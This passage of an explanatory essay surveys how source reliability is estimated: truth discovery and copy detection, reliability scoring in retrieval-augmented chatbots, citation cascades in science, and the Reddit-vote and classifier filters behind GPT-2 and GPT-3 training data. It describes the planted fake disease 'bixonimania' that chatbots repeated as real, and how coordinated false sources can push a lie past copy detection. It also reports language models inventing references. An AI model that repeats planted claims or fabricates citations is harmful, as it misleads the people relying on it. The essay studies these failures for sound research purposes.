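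The size of the difference follows from their model. Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources both give the true answer with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, these probabilities become 0.768 and 0.160. Each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies the odds by 400, and each disagreement divides the odds by 5. If the initial probability of copying is 20%, ten shared true answers raise it to 61%. If one of those ten shared answers is false instead, the probability rises to 99.8%.

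Since nobody knows in advance which answers are false, the algorithm repeatedly estimates copying, source accuracy and the true answers in turn. It gives a likely copier's vote less weight but doesn't discard it, because the copier may have found some of its answers independently.

In the paper's main example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all of them, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third, adding a few errors of their own. Choosing the employer listed by the most sources gives the wrong answer for three of the five scientists. Discounting copies corrects two of these. Only the first source correctly places the remaining scientist, Michael Carey, at UCI, while three sources place him at BEA. Once the algorithm also weighs the sources' accuracy, it chooses UCI in the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates are 97%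 for the first source and 40% for the third, close to the true figures of 100% and 40%.

The researchers then tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Head count | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar names | 89% |

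They also took a vote among only the ten bookstores that others were most likely to have copied. It gave the correct authors for just 58% of the books.

Weighting by accuracy helped here even without copy detection. But in a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, it did worse than a simple count of sources, because copying made some sources look more accurate than they were. Knowledge-Based Trust did not detect copying, and Dong and colleagues list this as future work. Detecting it is difficult largely because so many pairs of sources must be compared. The bookstores formed about 385,000 pairs, whereas 5.6 million websites form about 16 trillion.

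*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection fails when sources copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes that would reveal the copying. Most of the copied answers will be true, but an occasional false one can appear to be independently confirmed.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed how a deliberate liar could exploit this. They added false sources to a simulation with 25 others, 20 of which were copiers. When the false sources copied everything from an original of their own, even 1,000 of them could not get one lie accepted. But when that original was right about everything else and they copied only 80% of their other answers from it, four were enough to get one accepted. Five lies required more than 700 false sources. A good record on other questions can therefore help a source spread one falsehood.

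### Reliability scores for retrieved pages

A chatbot that retrieves pages also has to choose between conflicting sources, often from a much smaller set. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) adapted truth discovery to this setting in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. They argued against relying on reputation, because a source's reputation may not match its reliability and many sources have little or none.

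Their system prepares a set of factual questions. A language model answers each question several times, each time using documents from only one source, and may answer "I don't know". Other software groups answers that mean the same thing, and each source's answer counts as a vote. A source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out the questions it could not answer. In the next round, its vote has weight *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. With nine sources, a source with a *w* of 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1, and one with a *w* of 0.1 gets −0.1. When a user asks a question, the system uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant documents.

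In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and a third gave November 2017. A majority vote resulted in 2018. The system correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and that of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

Most of these tests used simulated sources and models that are now old, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Hwang and colleagues also tried to estimate the reliability of two politicians and an account on the social network X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, while fact-checkers' figures were 17%, 61% and 74%. These are close, but the news results may include published fact-checks of the same claims, in which case the system was partly recovering existing verdicts. The researchers expect more trouble with specialised topics, where there are few other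 sources to compare. Their voting rule also doesn't account for copying, so it could give high scores to a group of sites that repeat each other.

Even a correct reliability score helps only if the model uses it when writing an answer. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled retrieved documents as high, medium or low in credibility. On multiple-choice news questions where three quarters of the articles were fake, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT answered 23% correctly without labels and 41% with them. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 20% to 32%.

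They then trained models to use the labels. For each training question, GPT-3.5 received the correct answer and the labelled documents and wrote an explanation that referred to the documents' credibility. After training on these explanations, Mistral 7B reached 61% on the news questions. The training labels had reflected only a document's relevance to the question, so the model's learned use of credibility labels carried over to source reliability.

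The experiment did not show where good labels would come from, because the researchers had used language models to write the fake articles and so knew which ones to label as low. Even with those labels, the trained model got almost four in ten questions wrong. In their test of relevance labels on difficult questions that required several documents, replacing a search program's labels with perfect ones raised a trained model's score from 34% to 63%. Errors in the labels can therefore cancel much of the benefit of training a model to follow them.

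Work from 2026 still faces this problem. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tests its method under ideal conditions by giving every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every planted falsehood a score of 1. In a second test, a language model assigns the scores. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability value for its source, and limits its conclusions to cases where source information is enough to identify the unreliable documents. In both papers, the simplest way to obtain a reliability score is to assume one based on the type of source, which again means relying on reputation.

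Leaving the judgement to a language model has its own risks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked six models to review claims supported by faulty methods or impossible statistics. When a model saw one claim alone, it usually identified flawed methods, but it also criticised sound claims. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the models largely stopped acting on the flaw. Impossible statistics made a source almost as influential as valid ones did.

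Language models can also treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed models 80 false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against anything learned in training. Given one supporting news report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 21%. Given three identical reports attributed to different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%, even though the identical wording made the copying easy to see.

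Other models may do better. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reviews earlier tests and finds that results vary by model and setting, with some models overcounting repeated evidence. It may be safer to detect copying before the language model weighs the evidence, as truth discovery did for the bookstores. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) takes up that approach for disagreements among AI agents, which may also share their mistakes.

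## Citation cascades in science

Brin and Page compared links to scientific citations. Weighting by reputation ought to work better in science than on the open web, because experts do the citing and referees read most papers before journals publish them. But a claim can still gain authority in a peer-reviewed field without gaining evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind one medical claim and showed how this happened.

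The claim is that in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, which injures them. Beta-amyloid is a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

### One claim and its 675 citations

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language papers that might discuss muscle disease together with beta-amyloid or either of two related molecules. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement about the claim and every citation given for those statements, and labelled each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also separated the papers that reported data on patients' muscle from reviews, animal and cell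 experiments, and everything else. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data on patients' muscle.

The resulting network had 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim and 21 were critical. Greenberg ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to find authoritative pages. The top ten papers all endorsed the claim, but only four contained data on patients' muscle. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

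Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers, from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so they were not specific to this one.

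Greenberg named three mechanisms that gave the claim its authority. The first, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive data papers received 94% of the 214 citations to data on patients' muscle, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory's good reputation did not keep its own critical results from being neglected. One of those papers contained critical data that its own authors never cited, although they cited other data papers on beta-amyloid 104 times.

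Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that add no data. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

Path counts can grow this quickly because each new paper inherits the paths of the papers it cites. Suppose each review in a series cites the same experiment and all earlier reviews. The first review has one path to the experiment, the second has two, the third has four, and the number doubles with each new review. Ten reviews have 1,023 paths in total, all leading to the same experiment.

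Greenberg's third mechanism, invention, creates facts through citation alone. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the flat statement that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations given for claims about this timing, nine were to papers that didn't discuss it. Other authors cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Greenberg also found authors who cited a critical paper but reversed its meaning. One paper had found no beta-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three later papers cited it as confirmation.

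To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the equivalent critical evidence available to them. Five of the six critical papers then ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones.

Greenberg's study shows that a claim's authority in a citation network can be far out of proportion to the data supporting it. It doesn't show that the claim he studied is false, since he examined the belief and did no experiments on muscle. He also chose the claim for its importance to patients, not at random, so the study can't show how common such distortions are.

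### Why later citers add little evidence

Greenberg suggested that the belief might be an information cascade. In a cascade, people accept the prevailing view over their own information because they see an advantage in doing so. This can be reasonable for each person and still leave the group badly informed.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. Each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. The first two researchers follow their own evidence, and both accept the claim. Their decisions raise the odds in its favour from 1 to 1 to 1.5² = 2.25 to 1. If the third researcher's evidence points the other way, the odds fall only to 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5 to 1. The third researcher therefore accepts the claim regardless of their own evidence,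 and so does everyone after that.

A hundred acceptances now contain no more evidence than the first two, so the probability that the claim is true remains 69%. If 101 researchers had instead reported their private evidence, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time.

Scientists who cite a claim may not have private evidence to suppress. Many authors probably never knew of the data against the beta-amyloid claim, because no review article mentioned it. Greenberg also points to incentives, since researchers need something to say in a paper's introduction and a strong hypothesis, based on the current literature, in a grant proposal. He obtained nine funded proposals that discussed the claim and found citation bias or invention in eight.

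In theory, an unsound cascade is fragile because so little evidence supports it, and one good public test can end it, but only if people notice the test. Authors in this field didn't cite the critical papers, and nobody rebutted them.

Scientific papers openly cite the work they rely on, whereas copying on the web is often hidden. A reader could therefore ignore the citation totals and count the laboratories with data. For beta-amyloid, they would have found at least three independent laboratories with data against the claim and one, with mixed results, in favour.

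### Do findings that replicate get more citations?

One way to test whether citations generally favour sound work is to compare citation counts with the results of replications, in which other researchers repeat a study to see whether its finding holds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, did this for 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology journals, economics journals, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. A finding counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

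By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, papers in *Nature* and *Science* averaged roughly 40 citations a year, and papers in the economics and psychology journals ten or fewer. Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes. The papers they expected to fail also had more citations, so specialists could see reasons for doubt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees and editors may apply lower standards to interesting results, but they can't test that explanation with their data.

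The gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failed replication.

UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, misreported the difference of 153 citations as "153 times". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out the mistake in a 2024 blog post named after the paper, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. He also agreed with a reader, Carol Ting, who objected to sorting findings into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single new study reached statistical significance. A true effect can miss that threshold by chance.

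Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, raised the more basic objection that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In the data they shared with Raff, the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639, a standard deviation of about 710. With that much spread, the average citation counts of two random groups of 40 papers would often differ by 150 or more. Raff built a model that allowed for the spread, treated each field separately and followed citations year by year. It showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science.

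This criticism doesn't refute the original result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had adjusted for differences between the three projects and used standard errors designed to tolerate this kind of poor fit. Raff also used a different sample, of 139 papers, and could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80. They probably kept only the papers on which experts had placed bets. The evidence that failed findings attract more citations is therefore weak, but neither analysis found that replicable findings attract more citations in these fields.

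*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* drew on 190 replication attempts in the behavioural sciences and concluded that both measures miss some aspects of research quality. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* treats citations as a measure of scientific interest that does not predict replicability. Heavy citation also does not mean that somebody has checked the result, since *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies.

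### What citations and journals still convey

Scientific standing plausibly carries some information. When Raff added medical papers, those that replicated had higher citation rates. The same was true in machine learning, although he had chosen many of those papers based on his own interests. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers citing replicable findings were 6.1 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal listed in a major citation database, which is a small sign in favour of journals.

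Citations can also fall after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that publishing the failure reduced their citations by an average of 14%. Their sample is larger than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's and probably better evidence on this point, but a paper that keeps 86% of its expected citations has not lost much authority. Economics may correct itself less. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020. Few people cited the comments, and the comments did not affect citations of the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems.

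The replication projects also don't compare journal articles with less reliable sources, which is the comparison that matters most for a language model. Nearly all of the papers they tested came from leading journals. Citation counts might not separate good papers from bad ones within that group, but publication in such a journal still separates research from spam or invented statistics. The replication results are evidence against treating a famous paper as truer than an obscure one in a similar journal, but they don't show that a journal article deserves no more weight than an anonymous web page.

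### The references that language models suggest

People now use language models to help write reference lists, so the models' citation patterns affect which papers gain authority. In 2025 Algaba and colleagues reported that model-generated references resemble human ones but favour highly cited papers more strongly. According to Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), their experiments also showed a preference for prestigious venues, recent work and short titles.

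Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and gave each model the sentences on either side, the section heading and details of the paper. The model had to write a replacement sentence with the same number of references, so the researchers could compare its choices with those of the human authors.

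The models' preference for highly cited papers was strongest when the citation supported a claim. In those cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose papers with 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose, and GPT-5.1 chose papers with 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller when the citation expressed disagreement, and two models chose papers with slightly fewer citations than the human authors did.

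Human authors also contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disputed it, more often than the models did, in 19% of citations compared with 11% to 17%. Where a human sentence was critical, the models' replacements were also critical in 35% to 51% of cases and supportive in 13% to 31%. The reverse change, from support to criticism, happened in 4% to 8% of cases. Another language model assigned these labels, but labels from a second model and three human annotators showed the same tendency. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to this tendency.

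This resembles Greenberg's citation bias, but with a different cause. The authors he studied had careers and hypotheses to protect, while a model may simply reproduce the papers and agreeable phrasing that appeared most often in its training data. Liu and colleagues regard the cause as an open question. They also found that models may be less biased than people in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited those authors or their direct collaborators in at most 1.6%. A model would therefore be less likely to favour a laboratory because the author works there, though it might still favour it for being famous.

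Liu and colleagues found that models cited older work than people did, whereas Algaba and colleagues found that models tended to cite recent work. The tasks differed, and the 2025 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have known the newest research. Both teams found a preference for highly cited papers.

Some suggested references don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Because some real references also fail to match database records, they attributed to language models only the failures above the rate from before the models became common. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an extreme case, a surgery paper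 in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

Even the references that language models invent favour well-known scientists. When an invented title carried a real scientist's name, that scientist had on average 58% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent scientists, which suggests that models had supplied some of those too.

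Screening removes only some invented references. Manuscripts that moderators rejected from one large preprint server had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, so acceptance is some evidence of quality. But an estimated 79% of the invented references got through. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the references that matched no known work remained in the published version.

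### Retracted papers and an invented disease

A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is the clearest correction science offers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three models, given the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles, could tell that each had been retracted. The articles had attracted unusual attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

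For articles still in good standing, the models wrongly reported a retraction only about one time in a thousand. A reported retraction is therefore worth taking seriously, although the reasons the model gives for it are often wrong. If a model reports no retraction, that is almost no evidence that the article still stands. Thelwall tested models without web access, and a chatbot with web search can find the notice if it looks it up. In many wrong answers, the models seemed to have checked only the text they were given for a retraction notice.

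Repeating a withdrawn claim is a slightly different error from failing to recognise its retraction. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which Olmo 3 7B Instruct confidently repeated such a claim without taking account of later corrections. Next-word training makes such answers likely. If only 12% of the passages that cite a failed finding mention the failure, a model that learns to predict those passages will usually leave the failure out. Giving journals a higher sampling weight would not help, because most of the uncritical passages are in journals too.

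Scholarly form can also lend authority to a claim that never had any evidence. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, described such a case in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to screen use, and planted it in a few blog posts and in preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. She attributed the preprints to a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city and gave their lead author a name that translates as "the Lying Loser". She wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, and in the acknowledgements she thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

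Several chatbots still presented the disease as real. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, they first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens. She had expected some filter to exclude the preprints and thought there were too few blog posts to matter.

Osmanovic Thunström's account doesn't separate the effect of scholarly form from that of the blogs, and it gives no figures for how often each chatbot failed. She attributes the result largely to training data, but says she noticed it almost immediately. Retrieval is a likelier explanation for such a quick effect, since it needs no new training. Later, a peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited her work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as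 real, but she reports no measurements from before and after.

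## Reddit votes and the GPT-3 quality filter

OpenAI used Reddit votes as an easily obtained sign of a web page's reputation. It trained its 2019 model, GPT-2, entirely on pages linked from Reddit posts that passed a vote threshold. A year later, it used the same pages as examples of good text to train a quality classifier, then trained GPT-3 on text the classifier helped select.

### Three karma

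Reddit users post links and text to themed communities, and other users vote each post up or down. A post's score, or karma, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain that they turned to these scores because Common Crawl had serious quality problems and paying people to check pages would have cost too much. An earlier team had kept only the pages most similar to its test questions, but the GPT-2 researchers didn't want to assume which tasks the model would perform.

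OpenAI's researchers built the WebText dataset from the pages behind Reddit links with at least three karma. They took this score as a sign that other users had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny", but a page can be interesting or funny without being true. The dataset came from 45 million links and held about 8 million documents after cleaning. It left out Wikipedia because many test sets already drew on it.

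OpenAI did not publish WebText, so researchers usually study OpenWebText, an open copy built by the same rule. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. That averages about 1,900 documents from each of the top 3,100 domains and about six from each of the others. The BBC and the Guardian came first, with 1.5% of the documents each, and the Daily Mail came ninth. The voters also came from a narrow group, since 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

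There is some evidence that Reddit favours reliable news. *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing* (Weld, Glenski and Althoff, 2021) matched 35 million news links to outlet ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Links to extremely biased or factually poor outlets received 20% fewer upvotes than other news links. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) counted 7.5 million Reddit links to reliable news sites and 634,000 to unreliable ones, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Much of reliable news's advantage therefore comes from what people post, before anyone votes.

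A threshold of three karma makes little use of the votes. If a link to a poor outlet gets eight upvotes where a better one would get ten, both pass. The votes also influence each other. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out that posts with good ratings rank higher and more people see them. A few of the poster's friends could also supply three karma.

Some unreliable pages got into WebText. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) identified about 2.3 million documents that were in both WebText and its open copy. At least 272,000 of them, or 12%, came from news sites rated low or mixed for reliability. At least 63,000 had been shared in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined (restricted access to).

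### The GPT-3 classifier

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI returned to Common Crawl and used WebText to choose pages from it. As Brown, Mann and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and ended with 570 gigabytes. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of the data.

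The classifier used logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting items into two groups. Its positive examples came from collections that included WebText, Wikipedia and books, and its negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. The software counted the words in each document and assigned every word to one of a fixed number of slots. Training then gave each slot a weight, which was positive if its words were more typical of the chosen collections and negative if they were more typical of the general web. A document's score was

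*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ...

Here *xᵢ* is the count for slot *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the document is to come from the chosen collections rather than the general web.

The classifier's score measures how closely a page resembles reputable sources, not how reputable its own source is. The classifier had no information about who published a page, who linked to it or how anyone had voted on it. It also could not judge whether a claim was true, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but adds only one word to the count. The negative examples were an unsorted sample of the web, so they could include accurate, well-written pages.

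OpenAI did not simply keep every document above a certain score. For each document, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. In the software library they used, the chance that such a number exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)^(−α), and the researchers set α to 9. The chance of keeping a document was therefore

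P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^(−9).

The filter always kept a document with a score of 1. It had a 42% chance of keeping one with a score of 0.9, a 2.6% chance at 0.5, and a 0.2% chance at 0. Brown and colleagues wanted some low-scoring documents so that the data would not consist only of text like their examples. They chose α to match the distribution of scores the classifier gave WebText, so Reddit votes helped determine both the filter's examples and its strictness.

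Other developers copied the method. *The Pile* (2021), an open training dataset, used only Reddit-linked pages as positive examples for its own Common Crawl filter. Its creators set α to 3 to get the amount of text they needed. This kept 24% of the documents, whereas an α of 9 would have kept 6%.

### How often GPT-3 read each source

Brown and colleagues then added the reputable collections themselves to the training data and sampled most of them more often than their size warranted. WebText2 was an enlarged version of WebText, and Books1 and Books2 were collections of books from the internet. An epoch is one complete pass through a dataset.

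| Source | Epochs in 300 billion tokens of training | Share of training | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The WebText2 figures aren't quite consistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes through 19 billion, not 2.9.

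Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the tokens used in training. On average, a Wikipedia passage appeared 3.4 times and a Common Crawl passage 0.44 times. A statement in one Wikipedia article therefore counted about as much as the same statement on eight Common Crawl pages, whether or not it was true. Brown and colleagues accepted that the repetition would cause a little overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely, in exchange for what they regarded as higher-quality data.

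No step in this process checked whether claims were true. Reddit users voted on links, the classifier compared word counts, other software removed near-duplicates, and the researchers weighted each collection by their own view of its quality. A false article that was popular on Reddit could enter WebText2, serve as an example of good text for the classifier, and appear in training about three times.

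### Rebuilding the filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description to find out which kinds of text it scored highly. They used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples, and 240 million words from a September 2019 crawl as negative examples. On documents held back from training, the classifier reached 91.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 90.4%. F1 combines the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of positive documents it finds. The classifier could therefore tell the chosen collections from the general web, but these figures don't show whether it could recognise good writing or true statements.

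They first applied the filter to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, published from 2010 to 2019. School newspapers cover many subjects, and each school's location can be linked to census data. The sample was not random, because it included only schools that used one website template. The articles generally scored lower than professional news.

Topic and style had large effects on the filter's scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held equal. Pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. None of these features makes an article more or less true. A student's first-person account of a school event may be more accurate than a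 long piece about an election, but the filter would be more likely to discard it.

Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also had higher average scores. In a model that considered these factors together for 968 schools, each of the following went with an increase of about one point:

- a doubling of local home values
- a rise of 14 points in the percentage of people living in urban areas
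- a rise of 17 points in the percentage of adults with a degree
- a fourfold increase in school size

Each effect is small, but they add up. The predicted score is about 12 points higher for a school in an entirely urban county where a typical home costs $500,000 and 70% of adults have degrees than for an equally large school in an entirely rural county where a typical home costs $125,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. Under GPT-3's rule, an article with a score of 0.42 is nearly twice as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0.30.

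The model explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the effect of wealth is less certain than the others. Home values were no longer statistically significant when Gururangan and colleagues added either students' race or the local Republican vote to the model. The effects of adult education and school size remained in both versions.

### Reliable and unreliable news get the same scores

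Gururangan and colleagues then ran the most direct test of whether the filter favoured reliable news. They took a list of popular news outlets with reliability ratings, which other researchers had compiled from Media Bias/Fact Check, and collected 9,900 articles from outlets with high ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. If the filter favoured reliability, the first group should have scored higher.

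They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085) using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group that falls below every possible score and finds the largest gap between those shares. With samples this large, that *p*-value corresponds to a gap of only about 2 percentage points, so the null result was not just due to too few articles. Whatever cutoff score a developer had chosen, the filter would have passed almost the same share of reliable and unreliable news.

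Some of the high-scoring articles were plainly false. One, with a score of 0.93, alleged that the German government had begun to starve unvaccinated people to death. Another, with a score of 0.98, moved from official birth statistics to a supposed elite plan to "cull the masses". Both are too recent to have been in GPT-3's training data, but its rule would have had a 54% chance of keeping the first and an 84% chance of keeping the second.

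Experts rated outlets rather than individual articles, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate stories. The test therefore shows that the filter's scores did not follow these ratings, which is slightly different from showing that they did not follow the accuracy of the articles. But a filter that could recognise false articles would presumably have given lower scores to the group with more of them.

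Reddit users had given fewer upvotes to unreliable outlets, and their votes had helped to choose the positive examples. But the classifier probably missed this difference because it learned only from words. Unreliable news sites write about the same subjects as reliable ones, in much the same style.

The researchers also compared the filter with two human standards of good writing. One was examiners' grades on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with those grades (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether group travel is best averaged 0.05. At those scores, GPT-3's rule would keep about one essay in eight on advertising and one in 400 on travel.

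The other comparison used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Nonfiction and novels scored well, but prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than self-published fiction. This result matters less here because literary merit has little to do with accuracy, but it fits the same explanation. The filter gave higher scores to text that resembled its examples, and poems don't look like news or encyclopaedia articles.

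### A filter for junk

A defender of the filter can reply that OpenAI built it to remove junk, not to judge newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues note that much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. *OBELICS* (2023), a dataset of web pages with text and images, used a similar classifier just to keep pages that people had written. By that standard, a conspiracy article and a Reuters report should both pass. Removing spam may also raise the share of true statements in the data. The factuality test can't show whether it does, because it compared news only with other news.

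The benefit for training is also separate from accuracy. Brown and colleagues reported that filtering helped the model predict a range of outside text samples. A model can improve at this by learning to predict fluent prose, whether or not the prose is true. Later researchers measured the benefits of filtering more thoroughly, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

This defence is reasonable, but it means that training data described as "high quality" is not necessarily reliable. Gururangan and colleagues tested only the filter and did not train models with and without it, so they could not show whether it made GPT-3's answers more or less accurate. The extra weight for Wikipedia may well have helped.

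Developers have since changed the filter's positive examples more than its principle. Li and colleagues tested an approximation of GPT-3's positive examples alongside newer ones, some of which they still selected using the scores of posts and comments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters English web text by quality score but uses no classifier to filter its mathematics pages.

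## Classifiers that select educational text, and the case for no filter

GPT-3's filter favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or pages popular on Reddit. Two open datasets from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, instead use classifiers that favour text that teaches or explains. Models trained on these datasets do better on exam questions, but it is less clear that they repeat fewer falsehoods. Researchers have since questioned what these classifiers select and whether very large models need them.

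### How the two classifiers choose pages

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face describe building FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To find the educational pages, they had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Rating the whole collection this way would have taken too much computing, so they trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings. They ran the small model on every page, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model's decisions about which pages to keep matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%.

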